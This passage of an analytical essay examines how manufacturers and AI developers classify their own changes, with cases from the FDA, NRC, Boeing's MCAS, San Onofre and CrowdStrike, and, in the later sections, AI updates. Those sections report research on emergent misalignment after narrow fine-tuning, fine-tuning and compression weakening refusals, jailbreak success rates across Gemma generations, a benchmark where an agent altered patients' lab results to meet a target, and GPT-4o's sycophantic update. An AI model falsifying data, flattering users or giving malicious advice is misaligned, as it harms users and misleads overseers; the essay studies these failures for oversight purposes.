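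Innolitics sells advice on these decisions and gives no error rate for its AI classification, which is a reason to compare its count with another. The law firm Covington & Burling's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2025) counted 45 device letters in 2024, of which 11 alleged that a modified device lacked clearance or approval. Innolitics counts roughly fifteen a year since 2023. The two firms may define the category differently, but their figures are roughly similar. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) found that six of twelve device letters in the second quarter of 2026 involved modifications that the FDA said required a new 510(k).

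*Warning Letters* (2025), by the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, identified more than 80 letters that appeared to cite companies for failing to seek clearance for a change, compared with Innolitics's 40 up to the end of 2024. The lawyers did not state which years they covered. The FDA's public database goes back only to 2020, but they mention that other databases hold older letters, so their count may include some of those. They may also have included letters that Innolitics's AI put in another category.

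None of these is quite a count of wrong classifications. Covington found six letters about changed devices in the first quarter of 2025, of which four concerned the device's intended use and two its technology. In the intended-use cases, the company may have advertised an existing device for a new purpose, so its engineers had no change to classify. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara point out that the FDA can also send a letter because data about a change's effects are missing, even if the change itself is harmless. Abbott Point of Care received a letter in 2022 that faulted its tests of several changes to a diagnostic device and called for a direct comparison of the old and new versions. The company might have been right about the changes but lacked the evidence to show it.

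Innolitics counts 2 letters of this kind in 2021 and 16 in 2023. The number of letters depends on the FDA's enforcement practices as well as on how well manufacturers classify changes, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that manufacturers got worse at classifying. Citeline's *CDRH Official Links Reorg To Drop In Warning Letter Count* reports an earlier fall in warning letters, which an FDA official attributed partly to new enforcement practices and a reorganisation. Hogan Lovells' *FDA medical device inspections in 2025* reports that the agency has more recently been comparing companies' advertising and inspection findings with their original submissions. This should uncover more unapproved changes even if companies aren't making more of them.

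FDA letters can also arrive long after the change. One company shipped a software update in October 2022, and FDA inspectors did not examine its decision about the update until February 2026. Innolitics found no FDA letter about a manufacturer that retrained an AI model and recorded the change in a letter to file. Manufacturers may have classified every retraining correctly, or inspectors may not have reached the relevant files yet because AI devices are fairly new.

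### Why detected violations are not an error rate

Innolitics compares its 64 letters with the "tens of thousands" of letter-to-file decisions that it says manufacturers make each year, and concludes that the system works. It gives no source for that number. If the true figure were 20,000 a year, manufacturers would have made 110,000 decisions over five and a half years, and the 64 letters would be 0.06% of them.

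The same calculation makes nuclear power look equally good, since the 26 findings in 2016 are 0.05% of 49,000 decisions. But inspectors examined only 780 items that year and recorded findings for 3.3% of them, a rate about sixty times higher. The lower rate is accurate only if every unexamined decision was correct. Innolitics does not report how many letters to file the FDA's inspectors read, so its count can't be used to calculate the equivalent of the higher rate for devices. The firm calls the letters the tip of the iceberg, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence in the system.

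The 3.3% is not an error rate either, and multiplying it by 49,000 would not give a reliable count of errors a year. NRC procedures direct inspectors to changes that are complex or important to safety, so the screenings they read are not a random sample. If complex changes are harder to classify, the sample could contain a higher share of errors than the rest of the files. It could also contain a lower share, since operators may take more care over work they expect an inspector to read.

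Inspectors also miss some errors and leave others out of their reports. An NRC manual says that inspection reports do not routinely document minor violations. If inspectors recorded only half of the errors in the files they read, a recorded rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 6% in those files.

Regulators' figures also cover mainly misses, where a safety-relevant change was classed as harmless. An operator that evaluates a harmless change in full has wasted some money but broken no rule, so inspectors have no violation to record. The medical-advice company described earlier, by contrast, could see only its false alarms. Evidence of false alarms tends to come from complaints about delay. In 1993 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives blamed part of the FDA's growing backlog on applications for minimal changes and wanted a shorter review for them, according to Medtech Insight's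 *Abbreviated 510(k) Review for Minor Device Changes Sought by House Panel* (1993).

People sometimes disagree about the right class even when they know all the facts. In 2011 the FDA published draft guidance on when a changed device needs a new 510(k). RAPS's *In Major Victory for Industry* quotes a lawyer's view that the draft would require a 510(k) for many changes companies would have recorded in a letter to file, and that no changes would move from a 510(k) to a letter. Industry strongly criticized the draft, and the matter reached Congress. If the FDA had adopted it, a careful manufacturer that kept classifying changes the same way would have had a higher error rate when measured against the new guidance.

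### Classifying the same items twice

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reclassifying items whether or not anybody has complained about them. Software projects suit this method because many keep public records. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, examined more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects by hand. They concluded that 33.8% of the reports labelled as bugs were something else, such as a request for a new feature or a change to the documentation. Engineers at a nuclear plant should do much better, because the people who file bug reports have little reason to care about the label. Still, a third is a large share of labels to be wrong when the projects had been using them.

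Most of those errors resemble false alarms. Wijayasekara and colleagues (2012), in *Mining Bug Databases for Unidentified Software Vulnerabilities*, looked for misses. They checked whether security vulnerabilities discovered between January 2006 and April 2011 had first become public as ordinary bugs, before anyone recognised that they affected security. This was true of 32% of the vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, and 62% of those in the database program MySQL. Both percentages cover only vulnerabilities that were eventually recognised, so they exclude any still classed as ordinary bugs.

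Trained people also grade severity inconsistently. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2024) asked 196 users of a standard scoring system to rate security vulnerabilities. Of the 59 who took a follow-up survey, 68% rated the same vulnerabilities differently than they had the first time. The scoring system has defined categories and written instructions, as do the change rules in nuclear power and aviation.

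The EU's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, and its categories have proved difficult to apply. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the appliedAI Initiative (2023) assessed 106 AI systems for use in companies under the draft law of the time. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The study looked at whole systems, not changes to them, and lawmakers later changed the draft. But someone who can't tell a system's class will also struggle to tell whether an update changes that class.

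Disagreements between reviewers set a minimum for the number of errors, though they don't show who is wrong. Suppose two engineers independently sort the same 200 changes into routine and safety-relevant, and differ on 12. If each change has one right class, exactly one engineer is wrong about each of those 12. Together they have made at least 12 errors in 400 classifications, an average error rate of at least 3%. The rate is higher if they both misclassified any of the changes they agreed on.

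### What a random sample could establish

The most direct way to estimate the error rate would be to draw screenings at random and have competent people classify them again. Suppose the NRC drew 300 from across the country and found no errors at all. If the true error rate is r, the chance of drawing 300 correct screenings in a row is

(1 − r)^300

The chance of a perfect result falls to 5% when the true error rate is just under 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the perfect result would therefore rule out only error rates above about 1%, or 490 errors a year in 49,000 decisions. If the reviewers would notice only half of the errors they saw, the limit doubles to about 2%, or nearly 1,000 errors a year.

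Smaller samples provide much weaker evidence. The 2025 procedure requires inspectors to check at least seven screenings per site. If a plant gets a third of its screenings wrong, even inspectors who choose seven at random and never miss an error have about a 6% chance of finding no errors.

An error rate of 1% should be judged against how few changes go on to evaluation. At that rate, with 475 screenings a year for each reactor, the operator wrongly screens out about five changes and sends about five others on to evaluation. Even if all of those sent on belong there, screening would catch only about half of the changes it is meant to catch.

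To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the NRC would need to review about 3,000 random screenings and find no errors. The NRC plans on five hours per screening, so this would take 15,000 hours, more than three times what inspectors spent on the whole routine inspection of changes in 2016. A sample of 300 would take 1,500 hours, about a third of the 2016 total.

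## What leads the party making a change to classify it wrongly?

In a few cases, investigators have read the emails, screening forms and design records behind a company's decision to treat a safety-relevant change as routine. They found commercial pressure, descriptions chosen to avoid scrutiny, ambiguous questions and overly broad categories. Counts of violations don't explain why companies make these decisions. But the cases came to light because of a crash, a leak, an outage or an inspection, so they can't show how common each cause is.

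### Boeing: a new function described as an old one

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines sat further forward and higher, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was pitched steeply upwards. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each of two 737 MAX aircraft repeatedly triggered MCAS. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

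Boeing could describe MCAS to regulators as a new function or as an extension of Speed Trim, an older system that also moves the stabiliser. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reproduces records of a May 2013 meeting where Boeing employees discussed the choice. Someone had complained in the company's compliance database that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money in new manuals and training. According to an email summarising the meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim.

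Training mattered because Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Earlier that month, the programme's chief project engineer had listed the effects of adding MCAS as a risk to that goal.

The employees also put the plan to an authorised representative, who agreed to it. Authorised representatives do certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and are supposed to protect its interests, but Boeing employs them. In November 2018 the FAA began a formal compliance action over "undue pressure" on members of Boeing's certification unit, in incidents unrelated to the crashes.

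MCAS is technically part of the speed trim system, so the description was not exactly false. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS to regulators by name and called it new, and the committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications did so. But the employees at the 2013 meeting chose a description that emphasised what was familiar about the software because they wanted to limit certification and training.

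An international team of aviation authorities later concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as novel, because it used the stabiliser in a new way. The team believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood this, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document that examines a particular certification question. None of the 737 MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS. The team thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

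Boeing then made MCAS much stronger. The original version worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

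Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and that FAA staff saw it in flight tests. But the international team found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the expansion. Boeing's earlier description of MCAS as an "addition" to an old system probably made this omission easier, since strengthening an addition sounds less important than strengthening a new system.

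After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no breach of the rules. Counting violations would therefore not have revealed any error in the classification of MCAS.

### Why a lower class is worth having

The cost of a higher class could influence Boeing's employees even if they did not believe MCAS was dangerous. In the earlier calculation for the medical-advice company, the threshold for sending an edit to review was F / (F + M), where F was the cost of a needless review (£20,000) and M was the harm a review would prevent (£2 million). The threshold was therefore just under 1%.

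That calculation counted all of the harm, including harm to patients. Suppose the company expects to pay for only a tenth of it, through compensation and lost customers, so that its own M is £200,000. Suppose also that a review would delay a product launch and cost another £80,000 in sales, which raises F to £100,000. The company's threshold is now

100,000 / (100,000 + 200,000) = 33%

A manager who thinks there is a one in five chance that the edit is dangerous would therefore save the company money, on average, by calling it routine. Even a manager who never does this calculation may come to think of the edit as minor if every colleague talks about the launch date and nobody mentions the patients.

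### San Onofre: choosing the procedure before the design

Southern California Edison, which ran the San Onofre nuclear plant, chose the regulatory route for replacing four steam generators long before installing the new ones. Steam generators are heat exchangers, here about 20 metres tall, in which thousands of tubes carry hot water from the reactor. Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the replacements in 2004. In June 2006 it told the NRC that it intended to install them under 10 CFR 50.59, without prior approval. The final version of the screening and evaluation that were supposed to justify this is dated September 2009, the month installation began.

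Edison's specification stated the plan to use 10 CFR 50.59, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* says this imposed physical and other limits on the generators. The design team knew that the water around the tubes would contain more steam than in earlier designs. It considered several ways to reduce the proportion of steam but rejected them all. One difficulty was that such changes might make the generators harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59.

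In its screening, Edison listed many differences between the old and new generators. Each new generator weighed about 24 tons more and had 377 more tubes. But Edison sent only three items on to full evaluation, all changes to methods of calculation. It marked the rule's first seven criteria, which cover physical changes, as not applicable, and answered "no" to the eighth and last. Edison therefore never considered in its written evaluation whether the new generators as a whole might make an accident or malfunction more likely.

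Edison had plenty of precedent for using 10 CFR 50.59. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under that rule, and only 6 after a licence amendment. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that the rule allows like-for-like replacements without an amendment, and that the NRC and Edison took it to allow replacements of "similar design" too. That reading could let large changes through without an amendment, because a supplier can change a great deal about a machine and still call the design similar.

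In 2009, NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's package as one of 35 items and found no significant problem. The inspector who reviewed it had come to the job straight from college and was on roughly his second inspection of this kind. He recalled spending two or three days on it.

On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in one of Unit 3's new generators leaked. Vibrating tubes had worn one another down, and eight of them later failed pressure tests. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

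NRC officials disagreed afterwards about whether Edison should have asked permission. Investigators from the NRC's Office of the Inspector General identified at least 14 changes in calculation methods that Edison's screening had left out, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). An NRC specialist told them Edison had redone analyses to show that the new generators still met their requirements, which under the guidance should have triggered a full evaluation. The former head of the NRC's regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". He thought licence reviewers would have questioned the steam content, because Edison's criterion accepted up to 95% by volume and no other plant exceeded 90%. But the former director of the NRC's reactor office said 10 CFR 50.59 was never meant to stop an operator from buying bad equipment.

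The NRC eventually found, in its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* of October 2015, that Edison's conclusion that it needed no licence amendment was consistent with the rule. Edison had committed a minor violation by failing to give a proper basis for one change of method, and a more serious one by failing to verify the generators' design. NRC staff said that they lacked the information to tell whether the screening should have included the 14 missing changes. The rule doesn't require operators to document their screenings.

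San Onofre is therefore not a proven misclassification, although critics often treat it as one. Some of the evidence suggests an honest engineering mistake. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries said that the type of vibration that caused the leak had never occurred in such generators before, and that according to industry guidance, preventing another type would prevent this one too. Mitsubishi had an interest in saying so, but the NRC also concluded that nobody had recognised the flaw during design. If so, Edison couldn't have included it in an evaluation. Reviewers might have uncovered it indirectly during a licence review, by asking why these generators would contain so much steam.

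### Nihon Kohden: one "No" on a flowchart

Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions makes software that monitors hospital patients and sounds an alarm when a heartbeat becomes irregular. The FDA cleared the software on 29 July 2022. On 22 October the company released an update that let users enable a function for silencing alarms.

Before the release, the company completed a written assessment of whether the change needed a new 510(k). It selected "No" at decision point B2, which covered whether the change affected the device's "control mechanism, operating principles, or energy type". The company concluded that the update would not significantly affect safety and recorded this in a letter to file.

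FDA inspectors visited the company on 23 and 24 February 2026, forty months after the update. In its warning letter that June, *Nihon Kohden Digital Health Solutions, LLC* (2026), the FDA argued that the right answer was "Yes", which would have led to a new 510(k). It reasoned that a button for silencing alarms changes how the user controls the device, and that staff could miss an alarm for a life-threatening condition.

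An earlier inspection of the company, on 13 June 2023, ended with the result "No Action Indicated", according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1208893*, a commercial copy of FDA data. The update had been out for almost eight months by then. The listing doesn't record what the inspectors examined, so they may have read the assessment and accepted it, or never opened it. Either way, the result doesn't show that the company had classified the update correctly.

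The FDA does not accuse the company of answering dishonestly, and the question was easy to get wrong. An engineer might take "control mechanism" to mean the part of a device that regulates its operation, such as the circuit that sets a pump's speed. On that reading, a new menu option does not change the control mechanism. The FDA took the phrase to include how a person operates the device. The FDA's flowchart for software changes, described earlier, includes a more direct question about whether a change creates a risk of significant harm. An engineer would have found it harder to answer "No" if asked whether silencing a heart alarm could cause significant harm.

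Vague criteria cause similar disputes in nuclear power. An NRC branch chief told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that the agency and operators routinely disagree about interpreting the guidance on 10 CFR 50.59. Where a criterion allows two reasonable readings, a company may choose the cheaper one in good faith. An outsider can rarely tell this from deliberate evasion, because the company answers "No" on the form in both cases.

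In the warning letter, the FDA also objected to the software's labelling, an issue unrelated to the flowchart. The agency had cleared the software to receive data only from other Nihon Kohden devices, but the company now promised "device-agnostic compatibility" in its labelling. The FDA considered this a major change in intended use because nobody had validated the software with the additional devices.

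### CrowdStrike: lighter testing for a whole kind of update

CrowdStrike's mistake lay in its classification scheme. The company sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. Until July 2024 it had two main kinds of update. New versions of the program went through extensive testing and a staged release, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company classified the other kind, files describing newly discovered types of attack, as content, not code. An automated program checked these files, and CrowdStrike then sent them to all its customers at once, including those that had chosen to delay new versions.

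On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a content file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers needed repair by hand.

The company's own investigation traced the crash to a mismatch in code it had released that February. The format for one kind of content file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files of this kind accepted any value in the last field, so the program never needed to read a 21st value. The July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read one that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The automated checker had passed the file because it was written to expect 21 values.

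CrowdStrike's scheme gave every file of this kind the lighter treatment, so this could happen without anyone misjudging the July file. The company had a good reason for the scheme. Attackers can exploit a new technique within hours, and a customer who waits a week for tests is exposed in the meantime. In the earlier formula, F includes the harm from delay as well as the cost of the test, and a high F justifies less review. But CrowdStrike could still have sent the file to a small group of computers first and stopped after the first crashes. Most customers would have waited only slightly longer. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for content files after the outage.

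European aviation has a narrower exemption for data, which covers only values within a range already verified. The July file would not have qualified, because CrowdStrike had never tried the format with a specific value in the last field. The medical-advice company could make the same mistake if it treated its system prompt and retrieval data as content because they contain no code.

### Small steps and unreliable baselines

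A company can also under-classify a large change without misjudging any single step. Suppose a rule requires a review of any change that makes a pump more than 10% likelier to fail than before. An operator makes ten changes over several years, each of which raises the chance of failure by 4%. After all ten, the pump's chance of failure has grown by a factor of

1.04^10 = 1.48

The pump is 48% more likely to fail, but no change exceeded the limit when the operator compared it with the version immediately before. If the operator had compared each change with the original pump, the third would have required a review, because three such changes together raise the chance of failure by 12.5%.

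The 737 MAX is an example of a product that changed in many steps. The FAA certified the original 737 in 1967 and amended that certificate for each later model, including the MAX. The MAX's certification therefore concentrated on what had changed since earlier models and the areas affected. After the crashes, the US Secretary of Transportation appointed an expert panel, the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, to examine this system. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called for closer attention to how a changed part interacts with the rest of the aircraft and to the effect of multiple changes over time.

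Splitting a change need not be deliberate. Boeing's main documents about MCAS belonged to two certification plans, one for the stabiliser and one for the autopilot. The international review team found that disconnected groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for the FAA to recognise its implications.

A baseline can also be out of date. After the San Onofre leak, NRC staff noticed that Edison had made many changes to its steam generators over 25 years without recording them in the plant's safety analysis report. An engineer who compares a proposed change with such a report is relying on an outdated description of the plant. The NRC is supposed to check each operator's updates to the report within 90 days, but its Office of the Inspector General found that staff in two NRC branches had checked only 5 of the 21 latest updates in time. NRC staff documented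 reviews of only two of the six updates Edison submitted in ten years.

### The case for letting the maker decide

One argument for self-classification is that regulators have too much other work. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA issued more than 4,000 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, and more than 10,000 approvals for new parts. It also monitored the safety of American-designed aircraft around the world.

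If the NRC classified every change at nuclear plants, it would have to review the roughly 49,000 screenings and evaluations that operators now complete each year. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's 2008 inspection procedure allowed 172 to 212 hours for a sample of 23 to 52 evaluations, screenings and plant modifications, or roughly four to seven hours each. Even at four hours each, reading everything would take 196,000 hours a year, the work of about 110 full-time employees. The NRC could conceivably hire them, but every valve replacement and revised procedure would have to wait for review, including changes that make a plant safer. Reading every file would not guarantee the right answer either, since an inspector did read the one on San Onofre's steam generators.

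A second argument is that the maker knows the system best. A regulator that classified every change would still depend on the maker to describe it, which limits how much moving the decision to a regulator would help. The Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process found that early information from Boeing played a key role in the FAA's decisions about which parts of the 737 MAX project to oversee itself. The FAA at first delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it had delegated 79 of 91.

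Defenders of delegation can also cite aviation's safety record. The fatality rate on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, while the FAA relied heavily on company employees for certification work. Better technology, training and oversight contributed to the decline too, so the figures show only that an industry can delegate this work and still be very safe.

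The special committee also asked a range of specialists whether a completely new certificate would have made the 737 MAX safer, and they consistently said no. Their answer is reasonable, because a new certificate would have meant re-examining many parts that hadn't changed. But it doesn't settle whether the FAA would have examined MCAS more closely if Boeing had presented it as a new function.

No single person at a large company knows everything the company knows, which weakens the argument that the company should classify its own changes because it knows them best. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". In 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. Yet the chief project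 engineer who approved the 2016 redesign told congressional investigators that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing never gave the FAA the pilot's result, and no rule specifically required it to.

Self-classification works best when the people classifying a change understand it and have little to lose from a higher class. Most of the 475 screenings at a typical reactor each year probably come close to meeting both conditions. At Boeing, however, the people deciding how to describe MCAS knew that calling it new could mean extra certification work and more pilot training.

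## Why are the effects of AI changes hard to judge beforehand?

Boeing's engineers could have worked out from the design of MCAS what it would do if its sensor failed. AI developers often can't predict a change's effects this way, because nobody wrote the rules by which a language model turns instructions and training into answers. Even someone who knows the system well and classifies changes honestly can still be wrong. The number of lines or training examples changed is also a poor guide to the effects.

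### A few lines in Grok's instructions

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures after changes to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In February an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said the employee thought this would help and didn't ask anyone for confirmation (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). Users found the line in Grok's published prompt, and xAI removed it. Anyone who read the line could have predicted its effect, so even a brief review would probably have stopped the change.

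Early on 14 May, an xAI employee changed the chatbot's prompt to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball or the name of a streaming service. A computer scientist who tested it told reporters that someone had probably hard-coded the response and made a mistake that caused it to appear more often than intended, according to Newsday (2025). The employee had bypassed xAI's code review. The company said it would publish its prompts, block unreviewed edits and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

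The July failure was harder to foresee. On 7 July xAI accidentally restored a set of old instructions to Grok in a code update. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and the update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI blamed. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, which might have worried a reviewer. The other two look harmless. They told Grok to reply like a human and keep things engaging, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which in a thread full of hate speech means producing more of it.

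xAI identified these lines only by experimenting with the prompt after the event. Before it published its findings, Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, had pointed to a different line, which xAI had added days earlier and which encouraged "politically incorrect" claims. If people who could already see the harmful replies disagreed about which line had caused them, a reviewer reading the prompt beforehand would have struggled to predict them.

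### Narrow training, broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on subjects not covered in its new training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. A comparison model trained on secure code did not give such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

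The measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but the researchers had picked those questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026).

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are easier to overlook when someone classifies a fine-tuning run by reading the training data.

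Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. In their explanation, training on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters, because they are likely to give such advice, and the model then behaves badly on other subjects too. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all the misalignment that 6,000 insecure examples had caused.

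Other models are often less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code twice each, using different random seeds, which control the random parts of training. Only two models became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned in only one run, so a developer could not have predicted the second result from the first.

The length of training also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but it became misaligned as it continued training on the same kind of data. In five of the seven affected runs, the researchers could have avoided misalignment by stopping early, while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. However, a developer needs to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

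Researchers disagree about which models are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. A model with 14 billion parameters changed the most, and the two newest models changed the least. One of those two, with 27 billion parameters, hardly changed at all. Newer models may be more robust, but the researchers suspect that their training method had less effect on that model because of its unusual design. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised a 70-billion-parameter model's share of misaligned answers from zero to about 41%.

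### Harmless data, compression and new versions

Few companies would knowingly train a chatbot on insecure code, but harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. When tested on 440 unsafe requests, such as requests for help with crimes, every fine-tuned model complied with substantially more than the original had. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

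Compression makes a model cheaper to run, either by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) or by deleting some of them (pruning). It can also change many of the model's answers while barely changing its overall test score, so a manager could easily mistake it for a cost saving that leaves behaviour alone. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes earlier research in which quantisation switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong, although accuracy fell by less than 2%. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after compression. If 60 answers go from right to wrong and 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, even though 110 answers have changed. In another study the paper describes, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased.

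The harm from compressing a model does not reliably grow in proportion to the amount of compression. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that compression can either strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the safety of a model that handles images and text fell sharply as the share of weights removed rose from 30% to 50%. A company that measured a modest loss of safety at 30% could not assume that removing more weights would cause a similarly modest loss.

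A new model can be less safe than the one it replaces, though a customer may assume otherwise. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which AI agents were given performance targets that were easier to meet by breaking rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model altered the other patients' laboratory results. Of nine newer models, four broke the rules more often than their predecessors and five less often. Most of these differences were small enough to be chance, but two increases were not. The rate of rule-breaking rose from 40% in Grok 4.1 to 63% in Grok 4.20, and from 6% in GPT-5.1 to 21% in GPT-5.5.

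Google's open Gemma models also became easier to attack, then harder. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 34% against Gemma 3 and 12% against Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the result is tentative. A model can improve in one respect and get worse in another. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that text-only attacks succeeded less often against a newer GPT model than against an older one, but attacks that included images succeeded considerably more often.

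### GPT-4o: an update that OpenAI expected to be subtle

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and ChatGPT became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had expected a fairly subtle update and had not announced it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Engineers changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

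The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had reviewed the new version. The standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were mainly concerned about tone and style. Nobody formally flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the unease of a few testers.

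The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. People tend to like agreeable answers, so their ratings had probably made the model more sycophantic during training, and the same preference then counted in favour of releasing it.

The update went through a lot of testing but was still under-classified. OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The company treated the model's general manner as a quality issue, so doubts about it carried less weight. Like CrowdStrike's error, the mistake was in how the categories were defined. The medical-advice company would repeat it if it let clinicians block an edit that changed medical facts but not one that changed the tone.

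OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned optional trials with users before some releases, and promised to announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this happened often, managers would face pressure to ignore the testers again.

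### Four hospital systems and one sound update

A change can be harmless in the system that its maker tested and cause trouble in another. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
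- System C monitors patients after surgery. It sounds an alarm sooner for those whom A rates as high-risk, and later for the rest so that nurses don't get too many alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and decide when patients can go home, partly on the basis of C's results.

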